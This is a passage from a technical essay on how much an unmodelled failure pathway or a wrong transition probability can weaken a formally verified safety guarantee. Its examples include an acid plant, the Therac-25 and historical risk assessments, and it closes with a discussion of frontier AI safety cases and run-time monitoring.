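Both models may also have missed some of the same feasible transitions. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two samples by multiplying the sample sizes and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. For the message protocol, the same method gives 10 × 60 ÷ 5, or 120 feasible transitions, of which the two models together would have missed about 55. This estimate is very rough because the overlap is only five. It is also probably too low, because it assumes that the lists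 are independent, and language models trained on similar text are likely to overlook similar things. Newer models may miss fewer transitions, but a higher share of feasible proposals would not show that they do.

Reversing the order of the two steps would reduce the danger. The 2023 algorithm can analyse all the possible transitions of the Therac-25 in seconds. A language model could then judge only the additions that the machine does not survive. The model might still wrongly dismiss one as impossible, but a human could check the full list. This works only for systems small enough to analyse completely, and Shih and colleagues turned to language models partly because larger systems are too big for that.

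### The smallest change that breaks a controller

For systems with continuous variables, such as speed or temperature, engineers can design a controller by dividing the range of each variable into cells. In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) compute a margin for every cell and command, which is how far a disturbance can push the next state before it leaves the region that the controller's design relies on. They prove that the guarantee still holds if disturbances stay below these margins. For example, if the acid level should be at most 80% after a command and the controller can cope with anything below 90%, the margin is 10 percentage points.

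Such a proof is rarely possible for a neural network controller trained by trial and error in a simulator. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues therefore search for the smallest change in the simulator's physical parameters that makes the controller violate its specification (*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, 2024). One of their controllers steers a small car between two boundaries. They vary how strongly the car responds to steering and to acceleration, which may differ between the simulator and a real car.

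The search needs a score that shows how close each run comes to a violation. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car that must stay below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 119.6 scores 0.4. One that peaks at 120.2 scores −0.2, and the negative score means a violation.

Zhang and colleagues search in two layers. The upper layer selects a change in the parameters, and the lower layer searches for the worst run under that change. The upper layer uses the result to select the next change, favouring small changes that cause violations. A second version also compares the worst run with the one found under the original parameters. A controller tends to be overfitted to its simulator, so a large difference between the two runs suggests that a violation is near.

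They tested both versions on six systems and compared them with existing tools, which combine the size of the change and the safety score in a single search. They ran each search three times, with up to 10,000 simulations per run. The table gives the smallest change found to cause a violation, on a scale that combines the parameters. Since each system has its own parameters, the numbers can be compared only within a row.

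| System | Existing tools | Two layers | Two layers with comparison of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

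A search of this kind can only show that a controller is fragile. A violation at 0.156 proves that the tipping point is no higher than 0.156, but it could be much lower. For the lunar lander, the existing tool found no violation, although a change of 0.020 is enough to cause one. A safety claim needs a lower limit, below which no change can cause a violation. Ait Si and colleagues provide such a limit, unlike Zhang and colleagues.

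### Unknown causes and unknown effects

These methods change how the variables in a model behave without adding new ones. They can still cover many causes that nobody thought of. Lightning, corrosion or a faulty update might each make the acid plant's level sensor stick. The model represents all three as the same transition, in which the level rises but the reading stays the same, so a controller that survives that transition can handle it whatever the cause.

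The cracked pipe is different because the model cannot represent a leak if its states record only the acid level, the pump and the sensor. The engineers could add a state called "acid on the floor". The program would then check a jump to that state from every other state, and would correctly find that the controller survives none of them. But the same is true of any controller that takes any action, including one that runs the pump smoothly and never damages the pipe. To distinguish that controller from one that cracks the pipe, the engineers would have to think of adding a variable for pipe wear to the model.

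Meira-Góes and colleagues leave additional environment states to future work, but these states are unnecessary for some omissions. If a controller prevents violations under every possible sequence of the listed actions, hidden states in the environment cannot matter, because they can only produce one of those sequences. For example, if a radiation machine is safe whatever keys the nurse presses, its safety proof can omit a model of the nurse. This argument does not extend to the leak, because the leak can put acid on the floor without any of the listed actions.

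The Therac-25 itself had a fatal flaw of this kind. In the 2023 model, the turntable has two positions, one for each type of beam. The real turntable had a third, which *Turntable Positioning* describes as a "field-light" position for lining up the patient with no beam. As Leveson and Turner explain, the software checked the turntable only if a counter was not zero. The software increased this counter by one several hundred times during each set-up but stored it in a single byte, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass.

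On 17 January 1987, an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed the "set" button at the moment when a counter in the software caused it to skip the check of the turntable's position. The machine fired at full energy with the turntable still in the field-light position. The patient, who should have received 86 rads in total, died in April, according to *Software Can Kill*. The model includes neither the counter nor the field-light position. It also treats the turntable as part of the machine rather than the environment, so the method assumes that the turntable works as described and adds transitions only to the nurse's behaviour.

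This was the second overdose at Yakima. In September 1985, after an accident in Ontario, the manufacturer had modified the machine and reported that its analysis showed an improvement in the hazard rate of "at least five orders of magnitude". Three months later, a patient at Yakima developed striped burns on her hip. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault after such an improvement.

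## When transition probabilities are wrong

A hazard rate like the one that reassured the staff at Yakima is a probability calculated from many others, such as how often a part fails and how often nobody notices. Any of these may be wrong. Researchers in probabilistic verification have methods for calculating how large the errors can be before a guarantee no longer holds, which is the tipping point for a safety proof. But many of these methods assume that events missing from the model cannot happen.

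### Worst cases over sets of probabilities

A Markov decision process is a transition system that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. A policy chooses the actions, and a verifier can calculate the policy's risk by working backwards. With no steps left, the risk is zero unless the harm has already happened. With n steps left, it is the probability-weighted average of the possible next states' risks with n − 1 steps left.

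A robust Markov decision process replaces each list of probabilities with a set of lists that might be correct. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the result as a game. The agent picks an action, and an opponent called "nature" then picks the probabilities from the set that are worst for the agent. For a safety property, the backward calculation becomes

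risk(state, n) = min over actions, max over allowed P, of Σ P(next) × risk(next, n − 1)

The most familiar version gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. Suppose that after a certain pump command, the acid tank overflows with probability 0.01 to 0.03, its level is high with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and its level is normal with probability 0.6 to 0.9. To find the worst case, the verifier first gives each outcome its lower limit, which leaves 0.29 to distribute. It then raises the outcomes toward their upper limits, starting with the most dangerous, until the 0.29 is used up. The overflow gets 0.03, the high level 0.3 and the normal level the remaining 0.67.

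This shortcut requires the errors in different states to be independent. If they share a cause, such as a worn sensor, even evaluating one policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. The verifier can ignore this dependence and still get a valid guarantee, but a more pessimistic one.

Suppose an analyst starts with exact transition probabilities and widens all the sets by the same amount. The tipping point is the width at which the worst-case risk reaches the tolerated risk. Widening the sets never lowers the worst-case risk, because the wider sets still contain every probability the narrower ones did. The analyst can therefore find the tipping point by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. Twenty halvings narrow that range by a factor of about a million.

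### Three states and a missing link

A three-state model shows how much the tipping point depends on which probabilities may change. The system starts in "safe". At each step, it moves from "safe" to "near" with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays. From "near", it moves to "bad" with probability 0.001 and otherwise returns to "safe". Once it reaches "bad", it stays there.

Over 100 steps, the system has on average 0.98 chances to move from "near" to "bad", so the proven risk is 0.98 × 0.001, or 0.00098. Suppose the tolerated risk is 0.01. The table shows how much each probability can increase before the risk reaches that limit, if the chance of staying in "safe" or returning to it falls by the same amount.

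| Probabilities that increase | Increase at which the guarantee fails |
|---|---|
| "Safe" to "near" only | 0.103 |
| "Near" to "bad" only | 0.0093 |
| Both of these, by the same amount | 0.0056 |
| A new link from "safe" to "bad" | 0.000092 |
| Both existing links and the new one | 0.000091 |

If both existing probabilities rise by 0.0056, the system has on average about 1.52 chances to move from "near" to "bad", each with probability 0.0066, which gives a total of 0.01. The new link, which goes straight from "safe" to "bad", gives the same total with a probability of only 0.000092, about one sixtieth of the 0.0056 increase. At that probability, the system makes the jump about once in 11,000 steps.

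The difference arises because the system spends about 99 of the 100 steps in "safe" and only one in "near". Anything added to a link from "safe" therefore counts about 99 times, compared with about once for the link from "near". This makes the tipping point for the new link roughly the safety margin divided by the number of steps, which is also roughly the limit on model error per step given by Dalrymple and colleagues' formula.

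The factor of sixty is specific to this example, and an omitted link is not always so dangerous. If the model had left out the link from "near" to "bad", that link would have needed a probability of about 0.010 to break the guarantee. The most damaging omitted links start where the system spends most of its time and skip the intermediate states that the proof relies on.

The results look more reassuring when expressed as ratios. Both existing probabilities could be 3.2 times their modeled values before the guarantee fails. But no such ratio can be calculated for the new link, because the model sets its probability to zero.

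### The graph-preservation assumption

Many robust methods exclude the last two rows of the table by assuming that the uncertainty is graph-preserving, meaning that every set of probabilities under consideration allows exactly the same transitions. A probability may vary between 0.001 and 0.02, for example, but a transition with probability zero in the model stays impossible.

Suilen and colleagues explain that researchers often make this assumption to keep the calculation tractable. He and Parker (2026) make it for the same reason in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*. Their method handles several agents acting at once, and each transition is either impossible or has a probability with a lower limit above zero. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) examines which states stay equivalent under all changes to the probabilities, "provided that no new transitions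 are added".

The assumption matters most for systems that run indefinitely. If the only link to "bad" has probability zero, the long-run risk is zero, but if its probability is one in a trillion and the system keeps returning to the state where the link starts, harm is eventually certain. Many algorithms first use the graph to find the states from which an outcome is certain or impossible, and a single new link can change which states those are. Over 100 steps, however, a tiny new probability adds only a tiny risk.

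Dropping the assumption need not make the calculation much harder. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) let every probability change by up to ε, including those that are zero. In their example, two companies share a river. If both discharge untreated wastewater when the water quality is high, the quality always falls to normal in the original model. With ε = 0.05, it may also fall straight to low. Earlier work had shown that, for a single decision-maker, the worst-case probability of reaching a given set of states can still be checked in polynomial time. Berthon and colleagues note that this result holds even when the probabilities of some transitions fall to zero.

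#### Learning the graph from data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), shows where the assumption enters when the probabilities come from data. A shield is a program that restricts a learning agent to choices that keep it safe. The paper's shield starts with a budget equal to the tolerated risk. At each step, it allows only choices whose worst-case use of the budget fits within what remains. It calculates the worst cases from intervals around the observed frequencies, which are wide enough to contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence.

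The safety guarantee requires only that the true probabilities lie within the intervals. Graph preservation appears in a separate theorem, which shows that the shield loses little performance. In principle, the shield can account for a link that never appeared in the data, because the link's interval runs from zero to a positive upper limit.

The upper limit shrinks slowly. Suppose the three-state system takes 20,000 steps from "safe" without ever jumping to "bad". The 95% interval for the jump's probability still extends to 0.00018, twice the tipping point of 0.000092. Bringing the limit below the tipping point would take about 40,000 steps without a jump, and more if the 95% confidence had to cover all the transitions together.

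Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that such intervals can never prove a transition absent, with any number of samples. In their experiments, they assume either that the graph is known or that every real transition has a minimum probability. With a minimum, enough samples can rule out an unseen link. But a minimum of 0.001 would exclude by assumption every direct link with a probability between 0.000092 and 0.001, any of which would break the three-state guarantee. To be safe here, the minimum would have to be no higher than the tipping point of 0.000092.

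In the experiments, which included two versions of Pacman, the robust shields met their safety thresholds, while shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often did not when samples were small or moderate. This is good evidence that intervals protect against sampling error. However, all the samples came from a simulator of the environment in which the agent was tested. No number of samples from a simulator of the acid plant would reveal a cracked pipe that its programmers had left out.

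### Searching for the most damaging change

Another approach looks for the change that does the most harm. Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, imagine an attacker who can alter chosen transition probabilities by up to ε each. Their program tries a change, uses a standard verifier to calculate the system's probability of success, and adjusts the change to reduce that probability. On a grid with 225 positions and 20 alterable transitions, the search took just under five minutes.

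The attacker may be allowed to change only the probabilities of existing transitions, or to add new transitions as well. Oakley and colleagues illustrate the difference with a protocol for sending messages over a shared wireless channel. An attacker limited to existing transitions can make the sender wait longer before each attempt. If the attacker can add transitions, it can fake an acknowledgement, so that the sender moves on without having sent the message.

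They also simulated a robot crossing a grid of 25 positions. Before any attack, the robot had a better than 95% chance of reaching its goal within 200 steps. With ε = 0.3, an attacker who controlled five positions and could add transitions cut this to nearly zero. An attacker who controlled three positions and could not add transitions cut it only to 85%. Part of that gap comes from the number of positions controlled, but attacks that added transitions were more effective throughout the experiments. In a smaller grid with a hazard that the robot could not originally reach, the worst attack opened a route to it.

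A search like this may miss the worst change, because the success probability can have several low points and the program may stop at one that isn't the lowest. It therefore gives only an upper limit on the tipping point, as Zhang and colleagues' search does. Oakley and colleagues show that, for this type of attacker and a broad class of properties, interval methods can instead check the whole range of changes and support a guarantee.

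Their attacker can link existing states in new ways but cannot create a state. They suggest adding unconnected states to the model to represent unknown ones, but leave this to future work. In the three-state example, one could add an unknown harmful state that the system might enter from "safe" or "near" with probability ε per step. The guarantee would fail at an ε of about 0.00009, almost the same as for the direct link. The analyst would need to know only that entering the new state counts as harm. As with the added "acid on the floor" state, though, the calculation could not distinguish smooth pumping from rapid switching.

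### Computing the largest tolerable change

Most robust verification takes the size of the uncertainty as given and checks whether the guarantee holds. Finding a tipping point requires the reverse, which is to calculate how large the uncertainty can be before the guarantee fails. Berthon and colleagues listed this as future work in February 2026, describing it as finding "the maximal perturbation under which the strategy is still successful".

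For one decision-maker with a fixed policy, repeated halving solves the problem because each check is fast. Berthon and colleagues study a harder problem, in which several agents see only part of the situation, have limited memory and may work against one another. They show that checking whether a group can achieve its goal despite changes of up to ε is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger. This is an upper bound on the difficulty, so faster methods may exist. With unlimited memory, no algorithm can solve the problem in general, even when the probabilities are exact.

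Two months later, Kraske, Ho and colleagues published an algorithm that computes this kind of tipping point for errors in what a system observes (*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, 2026). Given a fixed policy and a minimum acceptable performance, it finds the largest error in the sensor model at which the policy is still guaranteed to meet that minimum. They prove that worst-case performance never improves as the permitted error grows, so searching by halving works here too. Their programs handled models with tens of thousands of states.

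Some errors in transition probabilities are fixed, as when a camera that is permanently out of calibration misreads a given scene the same way every time. Others may depend on everything that has happened so far. Allowing for history-dependent errors covers more possibilities, yet the calculation takes only polynomial time, compared with up to exponential time for fixed errors. If the exact calculation for a permanent fault would take too long, an analyst can use the faster one and accept a more cautious answer.

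The method leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, so it does not cover new routes to harm. It also has a version of the missing-link problem, because its policies only specify responses to observations that can occur in the original model. If the acid plant's level sensor could never give a blank reading in the model, the policy would have no instruction for one.

*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) measures strength by counting disturbances. A strategy's "breaking point" is the number of disturbances needed to defeat it. The paper gives algorithms for computing this number and for finding the strategy that can withstand the most disturbances. If no finite number would defeat a strategy, the algorithms compute how frequent the disturbances must be. An engineer may find it easier to judge whether three valve failures in one day are plausible than whether a probability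 is off by 0.0056.

For games between two opponents, a more basic question was still open in November 2026. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) asks whether there are always strategies that stay close to optimal, over all sufficiently long games, when the transition probabilities change slightly. Without such a result, a small error in the model could require a very different strategy.

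### Carrying a guarantee from model to system

The methods above compare models with the same states, but a proof usually concerns a simplified model that lacks some of the real system's states. An approximate simulation relation connects the model to the real system and quantifies how much of the guarantee is lost when it is applied to that system.

*Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate, 2017) measures the loss with two numbers, ε and δ. It compares the simplified model and the detailed system running side by side, with their random events coordinated to keep the two as close as possible. A relation specifies which pairs of states count as matching. While the states match, the outputs that matter for safety differ by at most ε. At each step, the states stop matching with probability at most δ. The simplified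 model must also be able to match every action available in the detailed system.

To carry over a safety guarantee, the verifier corrects for both numbers. It enlarges the set of harmful outputs by ε, so if the modelled acid level can be off by two centimetres, the proof must keep it at least two centimetres below the rim. It then adds δ to the risk at every step, and once more for the starting state. Over N steps, this gives

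risk in the system ≤ risk in the model, with the enlarged harmful set + (N + 1) × δ

For goals that the system should reach, the corrections go the other way: the verifier shrinks the target and subtracts δ at each step.

In the three-state example, with ε = 0 and N = 100, the guarantee holds if δ is below about 0.000089. This nearly equals the tipping point for the new link because a jump from "safe" to "bad" is one way for the system to stop matching the model. Because δ is added to the risk instead of multiplying it, the bound covers transitions to which the model gives zero probability. It also covers states missing from the model, since they can count as failures to match. The harm must still show up in the outputs, so the acid plant's outputs would have to include acid on the floor as well as the level in the tank. Like Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, the bound is pessimistic because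 it treats every failure to match as harmful.

Haesaert and colleagues can calculate ε and δ because they know the detailed system exactly. In their worked example, the detailed system is a set of linear equations with random noise, and the simplified model is a coarser version of it. Nobody has exact equations for a real acid plant with its pipes, joints and maintenance crews. Its engineers can calculate the largest δ at which the guarantee would still hold, but they need evidence from outside the model to judge whether the plant's actual δ is smaller.

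## Judging how strong an omitted pathway could be

In the acid plant, the safety claim fails if an omitted pathway adds more than 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ to the yearly risk of acid on the floor. Whether a real pathway could be that strong is a matter of judgement, as it was for Fisher's gene. Engineers can compare a possible omission with the pathways in their world model, or look at how much risk earlier models missed.

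### Removing a pathway and verifying again

Statisticians judge how strong an unmeasured confounder could be by comparing it with a measured variable, such as gender in the Darfur study. For a safety proof, engineers can compare an omitted pathway with one that the world model already contains. They delete the known pathway from the model, leave the controller unchanged and run the verifier again. The drop in the proven risk is the risk that the deleted pathway contributed.

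Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the tank can overflow in several ways and that the most dangerous is a stuck level sensor. The proven risk is 10⁻⁶, and it falls to 4 × 10⁻⁷ when the engineers delete the stuck sensor. That pathway therefore carried 6 × 10⁻⁷. To break the claim, an omitted pathway would have to be stronger by a factor of

(9.9 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ (6 × 10⁻⁷) = 165

The benchmark should be a complete route to harm, not a single event. If the tank overflows only when the sensor sticks and an alarm also fails, deleting either event removes the same 6 × 10⁻⁷ of risk, so adding the two results would count it twice.

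The factor of 165 is large only because engineers weakened the sensor pathway. They knew that sensors stick, so they installed a second sensor and an automatic cut-off. They also built a kerb around the tank and pipes that stops 19 out of 20 leaks from reaching the floor where people work. Nobody has designed protections against a pathway that nobody thought of. If the sensor pathway would carry a risk of 2 × 10⁻³ without its protections, an omitted pathway only a twentieth as strong as that could break the claim.

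| Benchmark (illustrative figures) | Yearly risk | Strength an omitted pathway needs to break the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor with every protection | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 165 times the benchmark |
| Stuck sensor with only the kerb | 10⁻⁴ | about equal to the benchmark |
| Stuck sensor with no protection | 2 × 10⁻³ | one twentieth of the benchmark |

The middle row is the fairest comparison for a leak inside the kerb, because the second sensor does nothing about a cracked pipe but the kerb catches acid however it escapes. An analyst should therefore remove the protections specific to the benchmark pathway and keep those that would also work against an unknown one.

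With the protections left in place, the benchmark also encourages engineers to work on the wrong pathways. If they made every modelled pathway ten times safer, the factor of 165 would rise to about 1,665, but the pipe would be just as likely to crack. This problem does not arise in the same way with confounders, because the researchers in Darfur measured gender's influence on injury without first trying to reduce it.

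Nuclear safety analysts already calculate risk with and without protection. "Risk reduction worth" shows how much the calculated risk would fall if a part never failed, and "risk achievement worth" shows how much it would rise if the part were certain to fail. A safety certificate for an AI system could likewise give the risk of each major pathway with and without protection.

One reason to expect omitted pathways to be weaker than unprotected modelled ones is that engineers learn about pathways partly from accidents, so they are more likely to know about the common ones. A pathway with a yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻³ would probably cause a spill within 1,500 plant-years, so a record of that length without spills would rule it out with 95% confidence. But ruling out a pathway a twentieth as strong takes about 30,000 plant-years. The records may also come from plants that never switched their pumps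 rapidly, in which case they would provide little evidence about water hammer.

### How much risk earlier models missed

Space and nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident, listing possible scenarios and adding up their probabilities. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compared the known risks of several systems with the total risks that later experience revealed.

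| System | Early total risk ÷ known risk |
|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | about 10 |
| Nuclear reactors (core melt) | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle | about 5 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| Delta rocket | about 1 |

Soviet engineers developed the Soyuz family under extreme time pressure. The Delta's designers started from an older rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that designers allow for unknown and underappreciated risks when a new, complex system is built under significant time pressure and cost or schedule has at least as much priority as safety. They put this allowance at about four times the known risks, rising to nine times in the worst conditions.

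The individual ratios are uncertain. The reactor ratio is based on three core-melt accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, against a 1975 prediction of one in 20,000 reactor-years. With so few accidents, the true ratio could be anywhere from just under 1 to nearly 12. Most of the rocket programmes had no risk assessment, so the researchers inferred the known risk from the history of failures.

The Shuttle's ratio probably understates how wrong people were at the time. The researchers estimated the known risk by taking a modern risk model and removing what NASA had learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, but they kept the programme's other lessons. In hindsight, the chance of losing the crew on the first flight was about 1 in 12. A 1982 estimate put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which was too low by a factor of roughly 80 to 800. A 1983 analysis that made more use of data came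 much closer, at about 1 in 35.

Both Shuttle accidents came from dangers that engineers knew about but underestimated. The rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold, and foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. The factor of five is therefore better evidence of wrong probabilities than of missing pathways.

If the acid plant's total risk were ten times its proven risk, it would be 10⁻⁵, still well below the tolerated 10⁻⁴. But there is little reason to expect the historical ratios to hold for the plant, because they come from systems whose known risks were far higher than one in a million. Benjamin and colleagues argue that reducing known risks often reduces unknown ones too. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began to photograph the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, which also helped protect it against tiny meteoroids. They acknowledge that a fix aimed narrowly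 at one scenario has no such effect. The acid plant's second sensor is that kind of fix, which can reduce the known risk a thousandfold and leave the unknown risk unchanged.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose a way to include the missing risk in the calculation. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. They add a cause called "unknown" and work out its probability from the total risk and the known risk:

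unknown risk = (total risk − known risk) ÷ (1 − known risk)

If experts believe that a system fails 30% of the time, and the modelled causes alone would make it fail 10% of the time, then the unknown causes alone would make it fail about 22% of the time. The experts' belief has to come from outside the model, usually from experience with similar systems. Launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli would doubt a claim that a new one will fail less than once in 500.

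They also define a completeness factor, which is the known risk divided by the total risk. The acid plant's claim fails if this factor is below 1%, because the proven risk is 10⁻⁶ and the total would then exceed 10⁻⁴. The factor could be as low as 0.05% if similar plants spill acid once in 500 years and nothing in the new design protects against the causes outside the model.

Accident records can give a rough estimate of the risk from causes that nobody has seen yet. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next accident will have a new cause is about equal to the share of past accidents whose cause has appeared only once. Suppose similar plants had 40 spills in 20,000 plant-years, and six of them had causes that never recurred. About 15% of future spills would then have new causes, a yearly risk of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per plant, or three times the tolerated risk. The estimate assumes that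 future spills will arise in much the same way as past ones, so it is least reliable for a new kind of controller.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often scientific arguments contain serious mistakes. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model puts the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. Ord and colleagues suggest 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable estimate of the chance that a risk analyst gets a simple calculation wrong.

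Their main case concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and used the survival of the stars to show that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the limit they calculated.

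The safety case had a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original figure. Correcting a serious flaw in an argument therefore doesn't always overturn its conclusion.

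*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano has put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. It argues that an error in the estimate is far more likely than that, so the estimate is of little use by itself.

If an acid plant with a seriously flawed world model has a yearly spill risk of 2 × 10⁻³, the same as with an unprotected sensor, the safety claim holds even if up to about one world model in twenty is seriously flawed. This standard seems realistic for a well-understood plant, but perhaps not for a system that deals with millions of people.

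Retraction rates and dosing errors do not show whether world models meet that standard. A computer-checked proof removes most of the calculation errors that such figures count, but it does not make the world model more complete. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is a more relevant example. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They understood the underlying physics and knew how much was at stake. But Ord and colleagues chose this example because the model failed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often models fail.

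A second argument can help if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Physicists argued that any black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. They added that if dangerous black holes did not evaporate, cosmic rays would already have created some, and these would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The second argument holds even if the theory of evaporation is wrong. In the acid plant, a kerb large enough to hold all the acid would be a similar backup, since it does not matter which part leaked into it. A second world model provides less protection if its engineers learned from the same textbooks and also overlooked water hammer.

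### Completeness in nuclear and AI risk assessment

Nuclear regulators use the term "completeness uncertainty" for the uncertainty that comes from risks missing from a model. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with it, and distinguishes risks that analysts know they have left out from risks that nobody has recognised.

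For a known omission, such as fires started by earthquakes, a plant's operator can extend the model or do a bounding analysis, which has to show that even the worst credible outcome would barely change the calculated risk. A bounding analysis cannot work for an unknown omission because there is no identified outcome to analyse, so Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins.

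The Commission's staff ask for less justification when the calculated risk is far below the limit. The least demanding category covers risks below roughly a tenth of the limit. The acid plant would easily qualify, since its proven risk is a hundredth of the tolerated risk. Even in this category, the staff check that the operator will monitor performance and can detect a decline in time.

A factor of ten happens to match the largest ratio in Benjamin and colleagues' data, so it is a sensible rule for risks that grow in proportion to the known ones. It is less useful for a missing pathway, where the absolute margin is what matters.

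Researchers on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) face the same difficulty with much less history to draw on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question how to make risk models comprehensive enough. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk from a chosen set of scenarios and reports the uncertainty in the total. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, can acknowledge that some risk remains. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that a "risk owner" must then decide whether to accept it. That decision is hard to make well if nobody has estimated how large the unmodelled part of the risk might be.

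Developers can at least search for missing risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they look for unknown risks before deployment, for example through open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave. One framework scored 0% on this criterion because it described no procedure for such a search.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a more systematic search. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those someone has imagined and those nobody has imagined. One team would write detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters would independently estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism, and one exercise required them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over a particular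 part of Atlanta.

Repeating this process moves catastrophes from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where analysts can assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot remove the deeper uncertainty, since the catastrophes that remain unimagined have no estimates. But if each new team keeps finding serious scenarios that earlier teams missed, the list is probably far from complete.

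### What monitoring can detect

Engineers can also look for signs of a missing pathway while the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues say that world models should be open to auditing or monitoring at run time, because the models' assumptions may hold only some of the time. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have validated for certain levels of visibility. The car has to keep checking that visibility is within those levels and decide what to do if it is not.

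That kind of check works only if someone has written the assumption down. A more general check compares what happens with what the model predicts, and it can reveal a pathway that nobody has identified. If a pipe between the pump and the tank cracks, less acid reaches the tank than the model predicts, and the monitor can detect the shortfall without any representation of the pipe.

However, the warning may come too late. Pressure waves weaken the joint over months, but the acid level reveals a problem only once acid is already leaking. To protect the claim against an omitted pathway with a yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻³, the monitor would have to prevent about 95% of the spills. More sensitive alarms would catch smaller leaks but also go off more often for harmless reasons, and operators may learn to ignore them.

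Monitoring works best for pathways that are often active but rarely cause harm. Suppose a company runs 1,000 plants, and each year 1% of them develop a crack and 1% of the cracks lead to a spill. The company would see about ten cracks a year but only about one spill every ten years, so it would have time to learn about the problem. A pathway that is active at 1 plant in 10,000 each year and always causes a spill adds the same risk but gives no warning.

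Ord and colleagues recommend a related test. If a risk model also predicts how often smaller accidents will happen, analysts can compare those predictions with the accident record. A mismatch would cast doubt on the model long before a major accident did.

### Can anyone justify a bound?

Critics of formal verification for AI doubt that it can provide strong guarantees about the physical world. They argue that proofs apply to symbols, and that the world models they rely on can only be rough approximations. They point out that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check the design of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but did not prove that the rover would land safely. Self-driving cars do not come with proofs that they will never crash, even though such proofs would be extremely valuable.

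The critics add that many of the worst AI risks involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model in the necessary detail. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the present state of the world. Someone would also have to inspect the actual machine to confirm that it matched the one in the proof.

These arguments are strongest against broad promises, such as a proof that a chatbot will never mislead anyone. A narrower specification can work with a much simpler world model. For example, a proof that a DNA synthesiser will refuse to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body, but it also doesn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Narrowing the specification makes the proof more feasible, but it can move the omission from the world model to the definition of harm.

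Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can allow for its own uncertainty. For people and other systems that are hard to predict, they suggest requiring the proof to hold for a range of possible behaviour instead of forecasting what each person will do.

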